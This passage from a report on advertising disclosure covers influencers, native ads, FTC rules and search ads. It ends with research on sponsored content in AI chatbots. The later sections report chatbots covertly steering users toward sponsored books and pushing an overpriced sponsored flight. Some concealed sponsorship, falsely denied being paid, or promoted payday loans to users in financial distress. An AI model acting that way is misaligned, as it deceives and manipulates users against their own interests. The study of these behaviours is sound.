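But inexperience cannot fully explain the low compliance, because the largest creators do no better. On YouTube since 2018, channels with more than a million subscribers clearly complied in 10.8% of their affiliate videos, compared with 14.8% for channels with fewer than 100,000. The ASA found no significant difference by number of followers. Hart had contracts that required clear disclosure, his own written guidelines and a team that reviewed his posts, and he still fell short.

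Vague wording is another part of the problem. *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018), the fuller version of Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty's study, found that a short "affiliate link" label was only half as effective as an explanation at telling people that the content was advertising. But better wording would help only the people who already try to disclose. In the ASA's sample, ads with no disclosure outnumbered ads with an inadequate label by almost four to one. If every influencer who wrote "gifted" or "collab" had written "Ad" instead, the compliance rate would have risen from 57% to about 66%.

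Weak incentives probably account for more of the gap. Sun and colleagues cite research in which disclosure reduced audiences' trust in influencers, although other studies found that it could make influencers more credible. An influencer who expects disclosure to drive followers away has a reason to leave the label out, and the chance of getting caught is small. The NAD handled 12 cases in 2025, while Sun and colleagues' sample alone contained roughly 97,000 non-compliant videos.

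Creators also seem to disclose more often when disclosure is easy. YouTube's Shopping programme lets creators tag products in a video and automatically labels each one "Earns commission". In 2024, 61.9% of the affiliate videos that Sun and colleagues collected from YouTube's Shopping tab clearly complied, against 12.9% in a comparison group from outside it. After they balanced the two groups by subject and channel size, the gap was still about 45 percentage points. Affiliate programmes that published advice on disclosure had a clear-compliance rate only 11 points higher than programmes that did not.

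Some of the gap in the Shopping result follows from the researchers' definition, because they counted every automatic label as a clear disclosure. Creators who use the programme may also differ from those who don't, and the researchers did not test whether viewers noticed the label. The result does establish that a label added by software appears without the creator having to remember it or choose the words. FTC staff have urged all platforms to build standard disclosure tools and test how well they work. EU law requires influencers to declare commercial content when they upload it.

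### Endorsers who do not exist

Generative AI lets advertisers create an endorser cheaply instead of hiring one. The 2023 Guides account for this by defining an endorser as a party that "could be or appear to be" an individual, group or institution. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Updates Endorsement Guides, Highlights Online Reviews, Social Media Tags* explains that the definition covers virtual influencers, computer-generated characters with social media accounts. The law firm Proskauer gives the example of Lil Miquela, a character with almost 3 million Instagram followers who served as a brand ambassador for the clothing retailer PacSun.

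Even when the payment is disclosed, the Guides require an endorser to have really used a product if the ad represents that the endorser uses it. A virtual character can't use a product, so it can appear in a jacket but can't truthfully say that the jacket kept it warm.

The FTC has since added a binding rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024. Among other things, it bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews and testimonials that are falsely presented as coming from a real person or from someone who has used the product. This includes AI-generated reviews by invented customers. Unlike the Guides, the rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties directly from businesses that knowingly break it.

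Since June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces a commercial ad to disclose conspicuously any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. The term means a figure created with AI or other software to look like a human performer, but not recognisable as any particular real person. The law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, exempts audio ads and does not make the broadcaster or website that carries the ad liable.

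The two measures address different deceptions. Labeling the shampoo company's invented dermatologist as AI-generated might satisfy New York's law, but the FTC's Guides require an expert endorsement to rest on an evaluation by someone with the relevant expertise. If no dermatologist has assessed the shampoo, the ad can still mislead people about the evidence for it. The New York label also would not reveal a payment. That matters little in an obvious commercial, but a virtual influencer's post can look like personal content, so followers may need to know both that the character is artificial and that a brand paid for the post.

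### When a few AI providers carry the duty

Influencer rules depend on thousands of people each remembering to add a label. A chatbot provider that sold recommendations could comply much more easily, because it would have a record of every payment and would control how each answer looked. It could label all the paid recommendations with one change to its software. Enforcement would be easier too, since twelve cases a year would be enough to examine every major chatbot provider, though that is far too few to police influencers.

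The Guides' rules on placement would apply to AI systems with little change. A disclosure in a chatbot's terms of service would be too easy to miss, as is one on an influencer's profile page. Each paid recommendation would need its own label, and a voice assistant would have to speak the disclosure.

Having only a few providers also creates a risk. Influencers decide separately, so some disclose even when most do not, but if a large provider chose a faint or ambiguous label, all its users would see the same poor disclosure. The provider would have much the same motive as an influencer, because advertisers are likely to pay more for a recommendation that looks independent.

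Providers can label only the connections they know about. In Sun and colleagues' Shopping sample, 22% of affiliate videos combined YouTube's automatic tags with other affiliate links in the description that the tool did not label. Similarly, if a chatbot relied on a web review that a manufacturer had secretly paid for, its provider might have no record of the payment. Influencers and brands would therefore still need to disclose paid endorsements themselves, even if the duty moved to providers.

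Some paid recommendations are deceptive even when the payment is clearly disclosed. The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of a website that ranks wireless headphones higher when their manufacturers pay. Disclosing the payments does not cure the deception, because the payments determine the ranking. The website operator is liable, and a manufacturer that pays may be liable too. If the website only earned commission on sales and did not let this affect the ranking, a clear disclosure would be sufficient.

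By the same reasoning, a chatbot that claimed to list the best running shoes but ordered them by payment would deceive its users even with "Sponsored" at the top. To comply, the provider would have to keep payment out of the ranking and sell advertising space separately.

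## Native advertising and whether readers notice the label

A disclosure helps only people who notice and understand it. Native advertising makes both harder, because a small label may be the only visible difference between an ad and the unpaid content around it.

At news publishers, journalists traditionally decided what to report while other staff sold space to advertisers, and readers could usually tell articles from ads at a glance. A native ad is made to look like the journalists' work. In 2015, for example, the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* ran an article headlined "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking", which a company called Brandpoint had produced and Bank of America had sponsored.

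Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, link the spread of native advertising to publishers' falling revenue from advertising and subscriptions. They cite a count in which 92% of the most-visited online news sites ran native ads in 2015–2016. Readers had also begun to skip or block ordinary ads, and digital publishing made it cheap to match an ad to a site's layout. Native ads were more valuable to advertisers the more they resembled journalism, which gave publishers a reason to weaken the old separation between the two.

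### The FTC's test for disguised ads

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) explained how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive practices to native ads. It drew on cases going back to 1967, when the FTC considered a newspaper column of ads that described local restaurants, including the chef's name and how the kitchen prepared a meal. The FTC suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" beside the ads in clear type, but warned that some ads might copy a news article so exactly that they would deceive readers even with the label.

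Under the 2015 statement, an ad's format is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about what the ad is or who is behind it, and if that mistake is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The ad can be deceptive even if all its claims about the product are true.

The FTC decides whether a format misleads by looking at the ad's "net impression", the impression left by the whole ad rather than by any one statement in it. In a 1996 case, a bookseller had mailed an ad that looked like a review torn from a magazine. It had glossy paper, a ripped left edge, a byline, page numbers and part of an unrelated article on the back. A sticky note with the recipient's first name read "Try this. It works! J." The FTC considered these details together and alleged that they made the ad look like an independent review.

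The net impression also depends on where the ad appears and who sees it. An ad written as a news story is likely to mislead readers on a news site. A picture of a sports car with an invitation to drive it probably would not, even among the same headlines. As with endorsements, the FTC judges an ad from the viewpoint of the people it targets, and considers the ad deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of them.

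The second condition is usually easy to meet. The FTC presumes that people care whether something is a news article, an independent product review or scientific research, so disguising an ad as one of these is normally material. Paid product placement in entertainment is an exception. If a character in a drama drinks a branded soda and nobody makes a factual claim about it, there is no claim that viewers might trust more because they don't realize it is advertising.

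A label can correct the misleading impression if, like an endorser's disclosure, it is easy to notice and understand. For native ads, the FTC gives more detail on three points:

- **Wording:** The label must be simple and unequivocal, such as "Advertisement" or "Paid Advertisement".
- **Placement:** A label in the body of an article may not correct a misleading headline, because some people read only the headline.
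- **Timing:** The label must appear with the misleading impression. A label on the page that opens after a click comes too late.

The rule on timing has a precedent in doorstep selling. In 1976 the FTC ruled against Encyclopaedia Britannica, whose salespeople had got into people's homes by pretending to conduct surveys. Using such a pretext can be illegal even if the salesperson tells the truth before the sale.

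The FTC ultimately judges a label by whether reasonable consumers recognize the ad as advertising, so a label can meet these conditions on paper and still be inadequate. In 2011 it challenged a group of fake news sites that promoted weight-loss products, even though some carried the word "Advertorial" in small print at the top. Experiments that test whether readers recognize ads are therefore relevant to the law, because a publisher has a legal problem if most of its readers mistake its ads for articles.

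### Lord & Taylor and the paisley dress

The FTC's first native advertising settlement after the statement was with the department store chain Lord & Taylor, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Settles With Lord & Taylor Over Native Advertisement and "Influencer" Promotion* (2016). The retailer had launched a clothing collection for women aged 18 to 35 over one weekend in March 2015. It paid for and edited an article in the fashion and pop culture magazine *Nylon*, which also posted a photo of a dress from the collection on Instagram with a caption Lord & Taylor had approved. Neither the article nor the post disclosed that the retailer had paid.

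Lord & Taylor also gave the dress to 50 fashion influencers and paid each between $1,000 and $4,000 to post a photo of themselves wearing it. Their contracts required them to tag the company and use the hashtag "#DesignLab", but did not require them to disclose the payment, and none did. According to the FTC, the posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users in two days and the dress quickly sold out.

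The *Nylon* article easily meets the policy statement's test for deception. Readers of a fashion magazine expect its staff to choose which clothes to feature, so an unlabelled article about a collection looks like the magazine's own choice. That impression is material because readers are likely to trust an editor's choice more than a retailer's. The FTC did not need to show that the article contained false claims about the clothes.

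In March 2016 Lord & Taylor agreed to stop presenting paid ads as independent, to make sure its endorsers disclosed payment, and to monitor its endorsement campaigns. The announced terms did not include a fine for the campaign itself, but each violation of the final order, which the FTC approved after public comment, could cost the company up to $16,000.

The case confirms that a publisher's name can't turn an ad into independent journalism. It gives much less guidance on labels, because the *Nylon* article had none. Most difficult cases involve labels that people overlook or misunderstand.

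### How search ads came to look like search results

Search engines faced the same problem before the term "native advertising" was in use. In July 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert asked the FTC to investigate seven search companies for mixing ads into their results. Google, which was not among them, promised to keep ads separate from its other content, as newspapers did. AlterNet (2001) reported that the company labelled its ads "Sponsored Links" and kept them out of its search results, which a spokesperson said "represent our editorial integrity".

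In their reply to Commercial Alert, FTC staff (2002) distinguished paid placement from paid inclusion. In paid placement, a website pays for a higher position in search results. In paid inclusion, it pays to enter the pool of sites that the search engine can show, or to enter it sooner, though this may not affect its position. The staff advised search engines to label paid placement clearly, because people might otherwise think the top results were the most relevant. They also wanted search engines to explain paid inclusion clearly, especially if it distorted the ranking.

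The seven companies ran 12 search sites, and 11 already put paid listings in a separate place. But some used headings such as "Spotlight", "Resources" or "Products and Services", which do not tell readers that the sites below have paid. The staff also cited a survey in which 60% of American internet users had not heard that some search engines charged for prominence. Even so, they took no formal action, and sent letters urging search companies to improve their disclosures.

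The letters did not resolve the problem. In Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, a journalist who had covered the industry since 1996 complained that the FTC seemed not to be enforcing its guidance properly. Mary Engle, who oversaw the FTC's work on advertising practices, told Marketplace (2013) that ads had become harder to distinguish from natural results and that the shading behind them used to be clearer.

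In June 2013, FTC staff wrote to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, asking them to mark ads with visual cues and labels that people would notice and understand. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *FTC warns Google, Yahoo, and Bing against 'deceiving' users*, the major search engines were then using shading and side columns to set ads apart. Later that year, Google replaced its shading with a small yellow "Ad" icon beside each paid result. In 2016 it turned the icon green, the same colour as the web addresses next to it.

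Google kept the label throughout these years, but the ads became less visually distinct. No single change looked like a decision to hide the ads, and at every stage Google could say it labelled them. A rule that only required a label would not have addressed this problem. The FTC's standard is whether people recognise the ads. Applying it could have revealed the problem, but that requires someone to keep testing users as the design changes.

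The 2013 guidance applies to whatever form search takes in the future and mentions voice assistants, so it seems to cover chatbots that search the web. In 2015 the full Commission endorsed the conclusions of both sets of staff letters, making it the agency's position that failing to clearly disclose paid search results is deceptive.

### Whether people see the label

Readers may notice a label, understand from it that someone paid for the message, and judge the message differently as a result. But they may also notice the label without understanding it, or understand that an article is an ad and still believe it.

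Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) used eye tracking to measure the first effect. They showed people a news page with a native ad and varied the position of its label. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, 40% of people looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle, and 60% when it was at the bottom. People were also more likely to recognise the ad when the label was in the middle or at the bottom, and the difference in visual attention helped to explain why.

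Most publishers put the label at the top, as Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* notes. That position has a legal advantage because the FTC wants the disclosure to appear before the reader is misled. But the eye-tracking results suggest that many readers skip it. A publisher could address this by putting one label beside the headline and another in the text. The FTC has similarly long required infomercials to repeat their disclosures.

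### Whether people understand what it means

In the eye-tracking experiment, at least 40% of participants looked at the label in each position tested, but only 17% of all participants identified the article as advertising.

The label's wording explains part of the gap. In another experiment, Wojdynski and Evans gave 242 people two stories, one of them a native ad that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. They tested four wordings of the label in three positions. Only 17 people, or 7%, recognised that the story was an ad. Readers were seven times more likely to recognise it if the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" than if it used "brand voice" or "presented by".

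In early 2017, Amazeen and Wojdynski showed the Bank of America article to a larger and more representative sample of 800 American adults, on a page from Vox, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Most participants received a native ad version, with a label that varied in wording, prominence and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it. The faint label used small, light grey type on white, and the prominent one used larger type on a red background. A comparison group saw the same text presented as an ordinary news article, with a separate display ad.

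Only 9% of the people who saw the native ad recognised it as advertising. The share varied with the label:

| Feature of the label | Version | Recognised the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Faint | 5.5% |
| | Prominent | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

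Amazeen and Wojdynski assigned the labels at random, so their results are good evidence that a label's wording and prominence affect whether readers recognize an ad. The statistical evidence for an effect of the logo was weaker. Even with the plainest wording, 88% of readers did not realize they were reading an ad.

The true recognition rate may be somewhat higher. Participants read the article and did an unrelated task before answering whether the page had contained any advertising, and those who said yes had to explain where they had seen it. Some may have noticed the label but forgotten it, or assumed that "advertising" meant banner ads. Many had paid little attention to the page as a whole, since only 27% of those who saw the Vox version could pick Vox as the publisher from a list of five.

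The ASA's *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025) used a more direct test. The research company MTM showed 1,900 people in the UK, aged 13 to 64, simulated TikTok and Instagram feeds that mixed influencer ads with brands' own ads, unpaid reviews and other posts. For each post, people chose "definitely an ad", "maybe an ad" or "not an ad". The researchers varied the labels on eight real influencer ads and showed some people no label at all.

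In the same survey, 52% agreed that influencer ads tend to be as easy to recognise as ads directly from a brand. But when tested, people marked brand ads as "definitely an ad" 74% of the time and influencer ads only 54% of the time. They marked influencer ads as "not an ad" 27% of the time.

People marked unpaid reviews as "definitely an ad" 51% of the time, almost as often as they marked the influencer ads, so they could tell the two apart little better than by guessing. They seem to have relied on cues such as brand names and a "salesy" tone, which a sincere review can also contain. The test used only four reviews, so the exact gap could easily change with different posts. Still, the result is a reason for caution about studies that count only correctly identified ads, because a reader who marked every post as an ad would get a perfect score without knowing which reviews to trust.

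The ASA's 54% and Amazeen and Wojdynski's 9% are not comparable because the British participants knew they were looking for ads and judged each post while it was in front of them, whereas the Americans were not warned about ads. Someone scrolling a feed at home is probably less alert than the British participants.

Only some labels helped in the British test. "Paid Partnership", "Commission Paid" and versions of "Ad" worked most consistently, while "#gifted" and "#thanks" often did no better than no label. When people ranked 16 labels for clarity, 37% put "Paid Partnership" in their top three, compared with 27% for "Ad", which the ASA has long advised influencers to use. One likely reason is that "Paid Partnership" shows that the influencer received money, which 70% said they wanted to know.

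Better labels would also make unlabelled posts more informative, but only if nearly everyone used them. Because influencers leave so many ads without an adequate label, a missing label is weak evidence that a review is sincere.

### Whether it changes their judgement

People who recognise a native ad tend to think less of it and of those behind it. Wojdynski and Evans found that they generally gave more negative evaluations. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, people who recognised the ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, while those who did not rated it at 4.46. Those who recognised the ad also felt colder towards advertising in general, rating it 34 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for the others.

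The experiments do not quite establish that labels make people more sceptical. Although the researchers could assign labels at random, they could not control who recognised the ad. Only about 65 people recognised the Bank of America ad, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest, so they may already have been more critical readers. A stronger test would compare everyone who saw a clear label with everyone who saw a faint one, whether or not they recognised the ad. With recognition this low, any difference would probably be small.

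There is good evidence that a label's position changes how many people see it, and that its wording and prominence change how many recognise the ad, though most still don't. The evidence that a label changes people's judgement is only suggestive. The FTC doesn't require better proof, because it presumes that knowing the source of a supposed news article matters to readers. That seems reasonable, since a reader who learns that a bank paid for an article and still finds it convincing has at least made an informed choice.

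### Why publishers may prefer a faint label

The same results give publishers a reason to keep their labels faint. People who failed to recognise the native ad rated the publisher about as credible as people who saw the ordinary article with a display ad did (4.46 and 4.39). Only the few who recognised the native ad rated the publisher as less credible. If recognising the ad caused the lower ratings, a clearer label will lead more readers to distrust the publisher for running the same ad.

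Amazeen and Wojdynski cite Mara Einstein's book *Black Ops Advertising* (2016), which presents evidence that publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that sponsored material was too easy to recognise.

Some publishers might still gain from being open. If readers object mainly to feeling tricked, a label they notice at once could do less damage than one they discover halfway through. Amazeen and Wojdynski raise this possibility but did not test it. They found that people who recognised the ad felt warmer towards journalism as a whole, at 60 on the 100-point scale compared with 51. In the ASA's survey, 80% of people said they preferred influencers to be clear about advertising.

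But every publisher benefits when readers think better of journalism, while the loss of credibility falls on the publisher whose ad they recognised. A publisher that improves its labels alone may also lose advertisers to competitors with less noticeable labels. A common standard would remove that disadvantage. It would work best if it set a minimum share of ordinary users who must recognise the ad, rather than only specifying the label's wording and type size. Large platforms and chatbot providers could measure this cheaply because they already test design changes on users, but they would have little reason to publish the results unless a regulator asked for them.

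## Sponsored content in AI conversations and agents

A chatbot provider can earn money from advertisers by selling space beside the answer, as a newspaper does beside its articles, or by letting payment change the answer itself, which is paid steering. Labels work much better for ads beside the answer, because each ad is a separate item and the provider can mark exactly what the advertiser bought. Paid steering may affect which products the chatbot mentions, how favorably it describes them and which drawbacks it leaves out, so there may be no single sentence to label.

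### Ads beside the answer

ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer in separate units labeled "Sponsored". OpenAI shows them to logged-in adults who use the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription, while its more expensive plans have no ads. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. It does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. Advertisers learn how many people viewed or clicked an ad but do not see the conversations.

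Other companies have made similar choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared the public documentation of six AI services as of May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot also puts ads below the answer, and introduces them with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation. Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Perplexity lets people buy products through its service but states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. Qiu and Mei found no public record of a working service that auctions ad space inside the generated text.

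Academic proposals go further, and some would let advertisers bid to influence an answer's wording as the model writes it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model first writes a complete answer without ads, and a separate system then inserts ad text, supplied in advance by advertisers, between its sentences. The original sentences stay in order, so a reader who could identify the ads could skip them and still have the original answer.

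Readers' acceptance of an ad in the middle of an answer seems to depend on whether it is labelled. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 258 conversations to test the same ad in four positions in or around the same answer, with and without a "Sponsored" marker. People who compared the versions in pairs tended to prefer those in which the ad was less visible, and labelling the ad moved their preferred position towards the end of the answer. A provider that labels its ads therefore has a reason to put them at the end, as ChatGPT does. A provider that leaves out the label can put ads inside the answer with less risk of annoying people, even though this design is more deceptive.

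### What answer independence promises

OpenAI promises to label these ads, to separate them from the answer, and not to let them influence what ChatGPT says. Anyone can check the label and the separation by looking at the screen. According to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), the first outside audit of ChatGPT's ads confirmed that they appear below the response. The promise that ads do not influence answers is much harder to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) that users cannot tell whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or the later fine-tuning. The center suggests regular independent audits and a ban on paid influence over chatbot responses.

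An audit of this kind would need something to compare the answer with. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities, for the same user in the same conversation:

influence = P(product chosen, with the commercial intervention) − P(product chosen, without it)

Suppose a chatbot recommends one brand's running shoe in 30% of conversations about flat feet. That figure alone doesn't show whether anyone paid. If the chatbot would have recommended the shoe in only 10% of the same conversations without the brand's money, the payment raised the rate by 20 percentage points. The provider can measure this by running its system with and without the sponsorship, but an outsider normally sees only one version.

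OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. This is useful evidence about whether the ads annoy people, but weak evidence that they don't influence the chatbot's answers, because people who don't notice that a chatbot is steering them have no reason to trust it less.

### Anthropic's decision to carry no ads

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, commits the company to keeping its Claude chatbot free of ads. It rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence over answers, and product placements that users did not ask for.

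Anthropic's argument against paid steering uses the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertising would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. The user couldn't tell which motive had produced a recommendation.

Anthropic also objects to separate ads like ChatGPT's. Ads earn more when people spend more time in a product, but the most helpful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Google's search ads support this concern, since they stayed labeled but came to look more like ordinary results.

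The case for advertising is that somebody has to pay for free access. OpenAI says ads help fund faster and more capable free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it probably gives up less by refusing ads, and it accepts that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It also hasn't ruled out ads permanently, and says only that it would be open about its reasons if it needed to reconsider.

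Anthropic's promise not to show ads in Claude is easier to enforce than OpenAI's promise of answer independence, because a single sponsored link would show that Anthropic had broken it. But Anthropic's promise that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers is as hard to check from outside as OpenAI's promise.

### An experiment with sponsored books

Experiments provide good evidence of what paid steering could do. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards. The researchers picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing without any influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

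Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, three American (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and two Chinese (DeepSeek and Qwen). In one version, the chatbot also showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In the first of these it disclosed nothing, in the second it used a "Sponsored" label and warned people in advance that it would promote some products, and in the third it concealed its intent.

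| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and conceals its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to a neutral chatbot raised the share of choices that went to sponsored books by 4.4 points, an increase that was not statistically significant. The share rose by another 34.4 points when the chatbot argued for those books. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

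The headline comparison, that persuasion nearly tripled the search figure, is accurate. But search placement had hardly any effect, since 22.4% is not significantly above the 20% expected by chance. Real search ads might work better if shops matched them to what people wanted.

Salvi and colleagues analysed the transcripts to see how the chatbots persuaded people. The chatbots nearly always praised sponsored books more than the others and often tied them to the reader's stated tastes. They also added caveats to the unsponsored books or gave them short, flat descriptions. Conversations with more of this neglect were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice. The researchers did not vary the techniques experimentally, however, so they cannot be sure that the neglect caused the choice. Outright fabrication was rare, so a rule that banned only false statements would not prevent most of the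 steering.

### Why the label made so little difference

The label and warning lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Disclosure may still have some effect, because the researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten points, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to roughly 12. But even a 12-point reduction would have left almost half the participants choosing a sponsored book, far more than with the neutral chatbot.

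The experiment cannot separate the label's effect from the warning's, because the same participants received both. If anything, this gave disclosure a better chance than it would have in most products, where people see a label but get no warning beforehand. Another small weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the undisclosed and disclosed versions, but ran the first in January 2026 and the second in February.

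After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. In the undisclosed version, only 22.3% of people noticed any steering, but those who did usually named sponsored books. The 35.1% score in the labelled version does not mean that only a third of people saw the label, because some may have seen "Sponsored" beside a book without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased.

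Salvi and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits what happened afterwards. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar. They then learned the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and could choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five points in all three persuasion versions, including the one with the label and warning. If people in that group had already learned everything that mattered from the disclosure, fewer of them should have changed their minds.

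The chatbots sometimes weakened the label by presenting sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality or relevance. Unlike a newspaper ad, a chatbot can comment on its own label, so a disclosure rule for chatbots would need to cover what the chatbot says about the disclosure.

The stakes in the experiment were low, since the books cost $7.40 on average and the participants weren't paying. Someone choosing a mortgage would probably look for a second opinion. Taste in books also leaves more room for persuasion than a choice between two identical phone chargers. But real advertisers would target people likely to want their products, which could make steering more effective. Repeated conversations might build trust in the chatbot or teach people to doubt it, and a single session can't show which.

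The persuasion may have done users little harm. Before learning about the sponsorship, people in the persuasion versions kept their books about as often as other participants, so they seem to have valued what they chose. Most of the harm in this setting would fall on the unsponsored authors. The user's loss is clearer when the sponsored product is worse or more expensive.

### Ads inside ordinary answers

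In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested ads in more varied conversations than book shopping, which already gets people thinking about products. They built a chatbot that worked targeted product mentions into its replies and asked 179 people to use it for tasks such as planning meals, writing a story and drafting a cover letter. Some participants saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply.

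About half the people who received the link did not notice it. Most people in the advertising groups noticed that the chatbot mentioned products or brands, but fewer recognised these mentions as advertising. Some assumed the chatbot had named well-known companies because they were popular, and others mistook the advertising links for references. When the chatbot used GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads.

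The ads could appear in places where newspaper ads could not, including users' own writing. One participant asked for a cover letter and received a draft that spoke enthusiastically, in the applicant's voice, about using Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials. If the participant had sent it, the employer would have read the ad as the applicant's own opinion.

Only four people clicked the "Sponsored" link, but about 18 asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One reported asking whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise and being told no. This suggests a disclosure duty that printed ads never needed. A chatbot should answer truthfully when a user asks whether a recommendation is paid for, so the provider has to tell it which ones are.

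Tang and colleagues included an ad in every reply where the assigned product was even remotely relevant. A commercial service would probably advertise less often, which would annoy people less but might make the ads harder to spot. The experiment also used only one label design, so a more prominent label might work better, as more prominent labels did for native ads on news sites.

### When the sponsored option costs more

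*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour a sponsor when doing so clearly costs the user money. The researchers gave 23 models the role of a travel-booking assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The owner's instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend either an unsponsored one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

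Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of customers whose messages suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. A human salesperson might do the same, but a customer who asks a neutral-sounding assistant for advice is unlikely to expect their job to change the answer.

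In another test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, but many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. In those cases, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The problem was again mostly emphasis and omission, since the models did not give false prices, durations or stopovers.

Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest rates of recommending the expensive flight and hardly ever described the sponsored alternative more favourably, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A provider can't assume that a model with good judgement about products will also follow advertising law without specific instructions.

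Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%, which supports the main finding. But the exact figures depend on which AI model judges the replies. Both teams used GPT-4o. When Maier and colleagues used other AI judges on the open models' replies, the rate rose to between 65% and 71%. Judgments varied even more on whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship, so the 65% average for non-disclosure is a rough estimate.

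The most troubling result concerned payday lenders, which offer small short-term loans at very high cost. The simulated user described financial distress, and the model had instructions to promote the lenders. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Wu and colleagues had found a rate of 71% for GPT-5.1. Labeling these promotions as sponsored would not make them acceptable. Advertising rules usually restrict who may advertise dangerous products and to whom, and a provider that sold recommendations would need similar restrictions.

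Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The table may matter less than the paper's title implies. Telling the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, without asking for a table, cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, so the user's clear criterion probably explains most of the drop. Such a criterion helps with flights, where price is an obvious way to decide, but would be less useful to someone who wants a good novel. The defence also depends on users suspecting a bias in the first place.

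Instructions from the company were less reliable. Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, and many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case. All the models in the original tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual rates are weak evidence about current products. The more lasting finding is that models vary, so a provider would have to test each new model before trusting it with sponsored products.

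These experiments show what models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT or any other service does this now. They also show why answer independence matters more to users than a label. Salvi and colleagues recommend that companies separate the system that makes recommendations from their commercial goals, and that independent auditors examine companies' instructions to their models. This agrees with the FTC's position that a label does not excuse a ranking determined by payment.

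### Ads that reach an agent first

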